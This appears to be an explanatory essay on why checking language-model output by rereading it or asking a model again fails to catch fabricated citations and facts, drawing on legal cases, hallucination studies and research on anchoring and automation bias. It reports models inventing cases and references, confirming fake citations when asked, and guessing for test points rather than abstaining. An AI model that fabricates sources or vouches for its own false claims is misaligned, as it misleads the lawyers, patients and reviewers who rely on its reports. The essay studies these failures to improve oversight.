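# Why human review of language-model output fails when the reviewer checks it inside the same tool

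## What counts as reviewing inside the tool

In 2023 a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied for his brief was real, and the answer was yes. The court in *Mata v. Avianca* later fined him because the case did not exist.

Human review of language-model output means having a person check machine-written text before anyone acts on it. Law firms, banks and public offices rely on it, and professional bodies ask for it, because language models sometimes produce false statements. Whether the review catches these statements depends largely on what the reviewer compares them with. A reviewer who rereads the draft or asks a model about it can compare the draft only with itself or with more model-written text.

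### How a model comes to state a falsehood

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, which is called pretraining, and then adjust it so that its answers suit users and score well on tests. Most people use these models through a generative interface, which is a chat window or drafting tool where they have a model write text, revise it and answer questions about it.

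This procedure doesn't look statements up unless the developer has attached a search tool. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, points out that a database with no matching record returns nothing. A language model, however, returns text even when it lacks the knowledge to answer the question. That text is sometimes an admission of ignorance and sometimes a fabrication, often called a hallucination, in which the model has made up a source, quotation or fact.

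Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a small example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts from an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Take a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, and accept a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

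err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test statements that the sorting gets wrong. The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability the model gives the accepted statements as a group and their true frequency in the training text. It tends to be small after pretraining. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones must therefore produce wrong ones. For facts with no pattern, the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The volume and page number of an obscure judgment are probably much like a birthday in this way.

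The bound applies to models that have only been pretrained. It does not prove that a finished product must fabricate, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication persists because of how models are graded. Most tests give a point for a right answer and none for a blank, so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

A wrong guess has the same form as a correct answer because the same procedure produces both. Legal citations are a clear example because their format is so regular. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a 2025 case in a Pennsylvania federal court, an attorney cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc." with a docket number, a state court, a date of March 27, 2019 and a number from Westlaw, the commercial legal database. According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), that Westlaw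 number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York federal decision dated one day later. A reader could not detect the error from the citation alone. Tone is also an unreliable guide, since a model may hedge on a supported claim and flatly assert an unsupported one, as Chaturvedi and colleagues note.

### How often current systems fabricate

Studies count different things, so there is no single error rate. In the longest series for law, Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default models of free ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% were false for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These are lower bounds because the study counted only cases that do not exist or that carry another case's name, and not real cases with an invented holding (the point of law the court decided).

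Results are similarly uneven in other fields. Five recent models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages they mentioned, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), and the best of them did about as well as the best model of 2024. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini fabricated 45.3% of its academic references and GPT-5-mini 11.4%, while Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, also current at the time, was at the opposite end of the ranking from GPT-5-mini.

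There is less evidence on the strongest models of autumn 2026, but it points to improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors than with the preceding model on conversations that users had flagged as faulty. OpenAI chose those conversations because they invite errors, so the results don't give an error rate for ordinary use. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 68%. The remaining 32% includes both wrong answers and refusals, and refusals do a reviewer no harm.

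A model's behavior when the right answer is unavailable matters more for review. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a passage from an American court opinion and asked which of several holdings the opinion was citing a case for, with "none of these" as a further option. In 1,670 items, he had replaced the correct holding with one from another case. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, had the highest rate, but Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 81%. Most of the six are small, cheap models, and they ran on their lowest reasoning settings, so the results show a tendency to answer but are a poor guide to error rates in a law office.

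Specialised legal research tools first search a body of law and then have a model write from what the search finds. This design, known as retrieval-augmented generation, helps within limits. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight such systems, which were built for research and used models ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, on European data-protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The rates per claim were far lower, so someone who spot-checks a few claims can easily miss the unsupported ones. On data-protection law, one of the better systems averaged about 18 claims per answer and only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, yet one answer in five contained at least one of them.

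The independent figures predate the current products. In an evaluation of commercial products published in 2025, which Demir cites, Magesh and colleagues found fabricated or unsupported content in 17% to 33% of queries. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) recounts a 2024 study of general chatbots in which the range was 58% to 88%. The failures in court are more recent. On October 2, 2026, a New York federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A public tracker that Demir consulted that month listed 2,203 court matters involving fabrications, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

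### Three acts that pass for review

Organisations usually respond to these figures by putting a human in the loop, which means that a person must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. That person is supposed to be able to notice an error and have the authority to stop it. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) summarises the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 as telling lawyers to verify all outputs and to keep supervising how they use such tools. But Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature regularly invokes human oversight without stating who reviews the output, what evidence they use, and what authority they have to overrule it.

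The evidence matters most here, as the *Tinch* citation shows. A lawyer can read the draft for plausibility, asking whether the argument holds together and whether the citation looks right, which it does. She can ask the model whether the case exists and says what the draft claims. The answer is more generated text, which may be correct but is not a record of what any court decided. Or she can enter the citation's number in Westlaw, find *Dolberry v. Jakob* instead, and know that the citation is false. An employer's log would list all three checks as "reviewed."

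Drawing on experience in investment banking, Ahuja (2026) writes in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* that reviewers catch certain faults on a first read, including a claim with no source, a derived figure that does not reconcile and a skipped step in the work. He did not measure this, but it is plausible because such faults are visible on the page. Reading the page does not reveal that a well-formed citation refers to a non-existent case. Beyond reading the output, his standard for evidence requires that a reviewer be able to locate, read and confirm the source of each substantive claim. A claim without a traceable source fails even if it is true.

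Inside review relies only on the draft, the reader's sense that it is plausible, and further model output. An independent check compares a claim with evidence that no model generated, such as the cited judgment itself. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, such as "this case exists and holds X". Confirming that the case exists checks only part of that claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable, because the authority must also support the proposition in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date. A reviewer may check some claims in a draft independently and leave the rest to inside review.

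### Four test cases

These definitions classify reviews by where the evidence comes from, regardless of which window the reviewer has open. Some cases are therefore classified differently than one might expect.

A reviewer who clicks a link in the chat and reads the judgment has made an independent check, even if she never leaves the generative interface. The model supplied the link, but the text she reads was written by a court. The check does require that the link reach the judgment and that she read it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten search-connected models and research agents, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that 3% to 13% had probably never existed. A working link proves only that a page exists. Because the model also chose the source, reading it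 can settle whether this judgment supports the claim but may not tell her that a later court overruled it.

**A reviewer asks a second company's model.** This is inside review, even if the two companies share nothing, but it can still be useful. When Demir accepted an answer from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model from Perplexity chose the same option, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%. (A decision model returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.) However, 12.7% of items went to a person although the correct holding was there, compared with 3.0% with Gemini alone. How much a second model adds depends on how often both models are wrong about the same claims. Demir treats their agreement as a way to direct a lawyer's reading, not as a replacement for it. If the second model finds the judgment and the reviewer reads it, she has made an independent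 check.

A reviewer who searches the web but reads only the AI summary at the top is still doing inside review, even though he has left the tool, because a model wrote what he read. The summary is more likely to be right because it draws on real pages, but it is still model output, and the legal systems that Das and colleagues tested also had real legal text to draw on. The check becomes independent if he opens the judgment itself, but not if he opens a web page that a model wrote.

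**An expert knows the cited case from memory.** This is the hardest of the four cases to classify. If she read the judgment years ago and remembers what it held, her evidence comes from the court, so checking the claim against her memory is an independent check, though it is fallible and no colleague can inspect it. If she only feels that there must be a case like that, she is judging plausibility. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether her recollection could have contradicted the draft. Even an expert with a good memory can rarely confirm a quotation's exact wording or page number. Experts are also less likely to remember the cases that newer models cite. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 citations each, while for GPT-4o models the median fell as low as 105.

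### Other ways for a false claim to get through

A false claim can also reach a court because nobody reviewed the draft. The filing looks the same, but a person who signs a draft unread knows that they have not checked it, while someone who has spent an hour rereading and questioning it believes that they have. An instruction to review carefully may help the person who skipped the review, but it probably will not help someone who believes they have already done it.

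Lack of knowledge is a separate defect. A person without legal training may open the right judgment and misread its holding. The evidence is then independent, but the comparison fails. The problem is often more basic for people who represent themselves in court. As Liu and colleagues describe, many have no access to commercial legal databases and do not know that a chatbot can invent cases, so they have neither the means to check nor a reason to.

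A filer deceives deliberately only if they know the claim is false. People who review a model's output inside the tool usually act in good faith, but they can overrely on the model, accepting its output when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional. It lists automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and not seek evidence against it, as one cause.

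### Ceremonial and substantive review

Review is ceremonial when it meets a requirement that a person look at the text but could not have changed the outcome if the text were false. It is substantive when a false claim would probably have changed the reviewer's verdict and the reviewer had the power to act on that verdict. Whether a review is substantive depends on the kind of error as well as the reviewer's effort. An analyst who recalculates the totals in a generated credit memo substantively reviews its arithmetic. If the memo also quotes a contract he never opens, his review of the quotation is ceremonial, however long he spends on it.

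Review inside the tool is therefore usually ceremonial for fabricated sources, except when the fabrication is clumsy or a second model happens to flag it. An independent check can also be ceremonial if the reviewer has no power to act on it. For example, a paralegal may look up every judgment cited in a brief and find that one does not exist, but have no way to stop the partner from filing it.

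## Why a check is worth little when its errors match the model's

The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* did check his case, but he used the model that had supplied it. The argument that such a check is worth little runs in four steps:

1. True and false claims in model output look nearly alike on the page.
2. A reviewer who stays inside the tool has only the page, what she already knows, and more model output.
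3. More model output shares causes of error with the output she is checking.
4. A pass from such a review therefore says little about whether a claim is true, unless she already knows the subject.

There is a serious objection to each step. Some of these objections are partly right, so it helps to measure how useful a given check is.

### What a reviewer can infer from a pass

A check can fail in two ways: it can let a false claim through, and it can reject a true one. Let p be the share of claims that are false before the check. Let f be the false-pass rate, which is the share of false claims that the check lets through, and let t be the share of true claims that it lets through. A fraction pf of all claims is then false and passes, while a fraction (1−p)t is true and passes. The chance that a claim is false, given that it passed, is

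P(false | passed) = pf / (pf + (1−p)t)

When f equals t, this equals p, so a pass carries no information. This can be true even if the reviewer is strict. If she strikes out one citation in ten at random, f and t are both 0.9, and the citations she keeps are as likely to be false as they were before.

In a hypothetical example, a brief contains 40 citations, 4 of them fabricated, so p = 0.1. The reviewer never rejects a real case, so t = 1.

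| Check | False-pass rate of the whole check | Fabrications left, on average | Chance that at least one is left | Chance that a passed citation is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for plausibility | 0.9 | 3.6 | over 99.9% | 9.1% |
| Three rounds at f = 0.5, errors on the same citations | 0.5 | 2 | 94% | 5.3% |
| Three rounds at f = 0.5, independent errors | 0.125 | 0.5 | 41% | 1.4% |
| Looking each case up | 0.02 | 0.08 | 8% | 0.2% |

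Reading for plausibility only lowers the chance that a given citation is false from 10% to 9.1%. The two middle rows describe the same amount of work, three rounds of review. If the rounds' errors are independent, a fabrication survives all three with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If every round misses the same citations, the second and third rounds add nothing. Two checks have correlated errors when their mistakes tend to fall on the same claims because they share a cause. One sanctioned lawyer used three rounds of AI review, which could fall anywhere between these two rows. The reviewer can't tell where from the results, since three passes look the same either way.

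The chances of at least one fabrication passing review assume that the four pass or fail independently. If a single habit of the reviewer made all four pass or fail together, the 94% chance would drop to 50%, although the average number that pass would still be 2.

The rate in the last row also depends on the reviewer looking up every citation. Suppose she reads first and looks up only the citations that seem odd. Reading flags 10% of the fabrications and the lookup catches 98% of those, so the false-pass rate is 1 − 0.1 × 0.98, or 0.902, almost the same as the 0.9 from reading alone. Many people seem to work this way. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a model's output and 51% said they do so selectively. Several of them mentioned intuition as a basis for deciding.

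### Whether false claims look different

For *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, Laflen (2026) asked Google's Gemini to write a paper, using real sources, arguing that buildings should do away with stairs. The result had a clear thesis and three references to well-known organisations. Only one reference, a World Health Organization report on disability, exists as written, and it doesn't propose getting rid of stairs. The only visible sign of a problem was that the references were rather short.

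Software that measures similarity between texts has the same difficulty. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write plausible false answers to 212 questions, then turned the true and false answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The embeddings of the false answers scored 0.86 to 0.96 for similarity to those of the true ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Text-only detection succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also recognised errors less often as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

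The best objection is that a model's wording sometimes signals doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from older OpenAI and Google models, along with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the default explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length didn't improve the answers. But when the explanation opened with words that matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers to believe. To choose those words, the researchers needed the probabilities the model gave its answers, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

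Left to themselves, models hedge less reliably. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by the share of its other answers to the same question that did not contradict it. They then averaged this confidence for each hedging phrase, such as "I think". For GPT-5, the average for a phrase was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on questions from a different set. When they left out sentences without a hedge, most models they re-examined ranked their phrases much less consistently. So a reviewer can probably learn more from whether a model hedges at all than from which phrase it uses. Even a hedge that perfectly matched the model's confidence would not show that an answer is right, because a model can give the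 same wrong answer consistently.

A refusal is the plainest sign of a model's doubt. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests, but 21.3% of the references it did supply had titles that matched no paper in four indexes. Across the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of all responses gave a title that matched no paper. A refusal is therefore useful to a reviewer, but the absence of one isn't much reassurance that the reference exists.

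Fabricated references also differ from real ones in many small ways. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports a classifier that used only the text of a reference, including the length of the title and the number of authors. "Et al." appeared in 22% of the real references and 5% of the fabricated ones. Given one real and one fabricated reference, the classifier would rank the fabricated one as more suspicious 87.6% of the time. The best single feature, the year, reached only 61.9%, so the classifier relies on combining many weak features, which people are unlikely to do by eye. The classifier's score fell to 67.2% for one model that it had not seen in training.

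### What an expert adds

Experts can catch errors that others miss, even when they review inside the tool, so the argument makes an exception for reviewers who know the subject. One of Laflen's students asked ChatGPT to define "end of use", a term from the field of electronic waste, and received a definition that better suited "end of life". She knew neither term and noticed the mix-up only when she compared other sources. A specialist would probably have seen it at once.

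The exception is narrower than it sounds, because people can know a subject without knowing its references. When the models that Topaz and colleagues tested named a real paper with a working identifier, they gave the right journal in 97.1% of cases and the right year in 95.8%. They gave the right author list in only 51.7%, and the usual error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. An expert who recognises the title and first author has good reason to feel sure, but would approve a false author list about half the time.

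Experts have also missed fabrications in their own field. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 66 citations invented from scratch, 50 had titles that suited the field. Checking a single part, such as the authors or whether the identifier works, can fail because each part may look partly legitimate. Confirming that all the parts belong to the same real paper catches such a citation. But this is weak evidence about what experts can recognise, because the peer reviewers may never have looked at the reference lists.

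### Why more model output can repeat the error

If a docket number appears only once in a model's training text, or not at all, asking the model a second time doesn't supply the missing number. A model from another company has probably trained on much of the same public text, so it may lack the number too.

Several studies have found that different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions did not explain the trend. If it continues,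 better models will make fewer errors, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models and models that write text made errors in the same places when they graded the same work, but the cause is less certain. Shared training is one possible explanation. It is also possible that every model read the grading instructions too literally, or that the human raters who provided the answer key disagreed among themselves. The data could not distinguish between these explanations, so some of the apparent shared errors may come from the answer key rather than the models.

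Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten model judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21, and that the ten together carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated measurements, n / (1 + (n−1)ρ), gives nearly the same figure when ρ, the correlation, is 0.21. By that formula, any number of judges with the same correlation would carry no more information than 1/ρ, or about 4.8, independent judges.

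A second check keeps most of its value when its errors have a correlation of 0.21 with the first check's. If both checks have the same false-pass rate f and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both pass a false claim is f² + ρf(1−f). At f = 0.5, that is 25% for independent checks, 30% at a correlation of 0.21, and 50% if the errors coincide completely. It is unknown whether 0.21 holds for fabricated citations. The figure is also an average across different models, and a model checking its own draft may well do worse.

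The strongest objection to this step is that fabrications vary from one attempt to the next, as the three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 did, while facts a model has learned tend to come back the same. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* ran each request three times. Citations that appeared in only one run matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two. Comparing models also helped, with a match rate of 16.5% for titles that a single model gave and 95.6% for titles that three or more models gave. Topaz and colleagues also found that fabrications vary. Fifty of their passages had been published with a fabricated reference, and the models almost never reproduced it, but usually made up a different one.

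More model output can expose a fabricated reference if each run has to produce the reference without seeing an earlier answer, as in these experiments. A reviewer who pastes in a citation and asks whether it is real is not running the same test, because the model continues from text that already contains the citation. Even with separate runs, about one in nine of the repeated citations matched no real work, although some of those were probably real works that the matching missed. A reviewer who discards every citation that appears only once will also lose some real sources.

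Asking the same model again may also become less useful as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors that vary across samples became much rarer in larger models, while errors that a model repeats across many samples stayed about as frequent or increased. Resampling therefore can't reveal a larger share of the errors that remain. The repeated errors often differed between models, which is a reason to ask a different model instead.

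### When the model can search

The best objection to the conclusion is that a model with a search tool can fetch evidence that no model wrote, and for some claims this objection succeeds. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that combines a language model with lookups in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. Its developers ran it on the same 100 NeurIPS fabrications. It marked 66 as likely fabricated and 28 as partly wrong, and it missed 6. A false-pass rate of 0.06 would leave an average of 0.24 fabrications in the illustrative brief, with a 22% chance of at least one remaining. That is much closer to the result of looking up each case than to the result of rereading. However, all 100 test citations were false, so the test doesn't show how many real citations the tool would wrongly flag.

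The tool does well because most of its errors have different causes from the model's. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) lists the usual causes of error in such software: mistakes in extracting the citation from the document, inconsistent records and gaps in the database. A missing record has little to do with how plausible a model rated the title. One check can also correct another. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for 75 references that the study's database lookup had classed as fabricated and found that 8 were real.

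False references now exist in print, so a search could seem to confirm a citation that a model invented. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* mentions an audit that counted 4,046 false references in 2,810 biomedical papers. But models seldom reproduce the fabrications already in circulation, so for now a search will rarely return a false match for a newly invented citation.

The larger limit is that these tools test only whether a work exists, so they would have passed most of the court matters in which someone misdescribed a real authority. A reviewer who relies on a model that searches also needs to know that it searched for this particular claim and that its summary matches what it found, and can settle both by opening the source.

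### Checking against the model's own sources

Users rarely open the sources a chatbot cites. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which people clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates among the systems tested.

*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, an interview study by Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), helps to explain why. The researchers watched 20 people at a London university use Copilot, the GPT-4 assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Most participants pictured it as a search engine that runs a query and summarises the results. That is close to how Copilot works, since it draws on a Bing search, but the belief led people to trust links simply because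 they were there. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, considered a cited page reliable because its address ended in .org.uk. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to advertise training for conversations with people in distress, with "thyme" as part of a mnemonic. The participant still thought the health claims were correct because they seemed logical, but then began to wonder whether they were.

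Participants knew they should check anything important. Many said they would use a search engine, often the same kind of search they believed Copilot had used to produce the answer. Seymour and colleagues ask whether checking a claim against the model's own sources does much to verify it.

Opening the page the model read will reveal whether the model misreported it. But if the page itself is wrong, the reviewer and the model will both be wrong, and their agreement is no evidence that the claim is true. A reviewer checking what a court held can safely use the same judgment the model read, because the judgment is the authority on that question. Whether thyme causes bleeding is worth checking in a second, unrelated source.

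The study was small and most participants were young women, so it can't show how common these beliefs are. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), whether people checked an answer depended more on their own habits than on the question. Those who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check an answer elsewhere, and when they did, they were more favourable to AI sources. The people who most need an independent check may therefore be the most inclined to choose one likely to repeat the model's errors.

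### Reading laterally

Teachers of web literacy faced a version of this problem before chatbots existed. In *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew observed 10 historians, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they judged live websites. *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'* (Stanford News, 2017) describes one task in which participants read an article on bullying from the American College of Pediatricians, a small advocacy group whose name resembles that of the main professional body. Most historians thought both organisations' sites were reliable, and the students overwhelmingly preferred the advocacy group's site. The fact checkers quickly identified the advocacy group's position.

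The historians and students read vertically, staying on the site and judging it by its logo, references and address. The fact checkers read laterally, glancing at the page and then opening new tabs to see what others said about the group behind it. Wineburg and McGrew, as quoted by Digital Promise, call close reading of a source that one can't yet trust "a colossal waste of time". Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) write in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* that the first aim of leaving the page is to find out whether someone has already checked the claim.

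Reviewing output inside the tool is vertical reading, with the added difficulty that the chatbot can reply to the reviewer. Laflen draws the same parallel, but it has limits. A lateral reader can often judge many of a website's claims at once by finding out who runs it. A reviewer has to check a chatbot's claims one by one, even when they know which company runs it, because the same model produces true and false citations in the same answer. Leaving the page isn't enough either, since some of the historians and students who opened other sites clicked indiscriminately on high-ranking search results.

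A model can still help with the search. Mike Caulfield created SIFT, a widely taught routine for checking online claims. He now has students use a search-connected model as a workbench, but tells them to eventually ground claims in sources outside it. His *SIFT for AI* describes an exercise in which students start from a report that chocolate improves memory and follow the model's links to the original study. This often takes two steps because the first link leads to a news page. The study's highlights mention flavanols, a group of compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate.

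## Reading fluent text as a draft to be improved

A fact checker can leave a web page early because she doesn't have to edit it, but a reviewer who receives a finished memo has editing to do. She can improve the memo by shortening a sentence, moving a paragraph and cutting a repetition, all without checking whether the case it cites exists.

### How checking turns into editing

A lawyer who writes a brief herself normally finds a case before she describes it. A generated draft describes the case first, and the brief looks complete whether or not anyone ever looks for the case. Spinellis describes the same change for programmers in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. Someone who doesn't understand a program usually can't edit it successfully, so the failed attempt shows that they don't understand it. Someone reviewing a generated edit that has passed automated tests can approve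 it while wrongly believing they understand it.

A reviewer who treats the output as a draft focuses on faults of wording and structure, because she can see them and knows how to fix them. She may well tighten a sentence that contains a fabricated citation without checking the citation, which makes the sentence more convincing.

Hospitals have the best records of how people edit generated text. Several American health systems use a model to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, and clinicians can edit the draft or write their own reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such drafts. In one primary care trial, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, saved no time replying and sent longer replies. In examples from that trial, physicians kept the draft's pleasantries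 but changed its substance. In another study, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

These clinicians did not approve everything they saw. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all drafts in live pilots needed edits before sending. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), errors and unnecessary details in the drafts can give physicians more editing to do.

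How much a reviewer edits is a poor guide to how many errors they catch. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, a summary of the study for clinicians, reports that physicians on average failed to fix 66.6% of the faulty drafts, or between two and three of the four. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

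The simulation shows that qualified readers often send a draft's errors even when they have the draft open and can change anything in it. With only 20 physicians and four faulty drafts, the average could easily have come out somewhat higher or lower. The simulation also can't measure how often such errors reach real patients, because clinicians in live use set most drafts aside.

### How the draft sets the starting point

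Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on an initial suggestion. A lawyer who asks what a court held has to form an answer. If the draft already contains one, she is more likely to ask whether it is acceptable, and she will tend to depart from it only when something prompts her to.

The patient-message studies show small signs of this. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which six radiation oncologists answered 100 invented patient messages. When they worked from GPT-4 drafts, their replies were longer and more consistent with each other than when they wrote unaided. Consistency is often welcome, but about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death, and a reviewer who stays close to the drafts will also stay close to the dangerous ones.

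Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran the largest experiment on this kind of review. They recruited 2,784 paid online participants in the United States to collect carbon dioxide emission figures from tables in company reports. Each participant worked through ten items that came with a suggested answer, supposedly from an AI system but in fact prepared by the researchers. The experiment varied three things at random:

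- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether a participant who marked a suggestion as wrong also had to correct it
- whether accurate work earned a bonus

A week before the task, participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey.

Participants who had to correct the errors they marked engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, including demographic traits such as age. Sceptical participants found errors more reliably, while those who favoured automation tended to accept the suggestions. The task had a clear right answer in the company's own table, so a lack of evidence can't explain these failures.

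The effect of the correction rule is the more useful result for organisations because they control such rules. Marking a claim as false usually creates work for the reviewer. A lawyer who doubts a citation has to find a real case to replace it or rewrite the argument without one, whereas approving the citation adds no work that day.

Anchoring also makes human review less independent of the model. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work finding that people who correct a machine's labels make more systematic mistakes than people who label data from scratch, whose mistakes are fairly random. A lawyer working alone would rarely invent the same holding as a language model. Once she starts from the model's version, her errors are correlated with the model's, so a reader learns less from her approval.

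The reviewer may not notice this happening. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students worked on diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy rose overall, most among the students who had done worst without help, but 26 students got worse. Both they and the 65 who improved rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students who got worse knew the AI had influenced them, but apparently not that it had made them less accurate.

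### Acting on wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to a machine's suggestions, in pilots. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a related failure, complacency, a person monitors a system less closely because it has worked well so far. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes an early explanation by Skitka and colleagues, who thought automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to fully process what they have.

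The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which predates the use of language models for such work, clearly shows errors of commission. Sánchez (2026) describes its design in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI product suggested a category for every image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

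| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings, right suggestion | Correct readings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were more than 33 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right, although they could see the image throughout. Sánchez warns against applying these figures to clinics, since the AI was simulated, nobody's health depended on the readings, and real systems make far fewer errors. The study also didn't include unaided readings, so part of the gap could come from right suggestions helping the radiologists rather than wrong ones hurting them.

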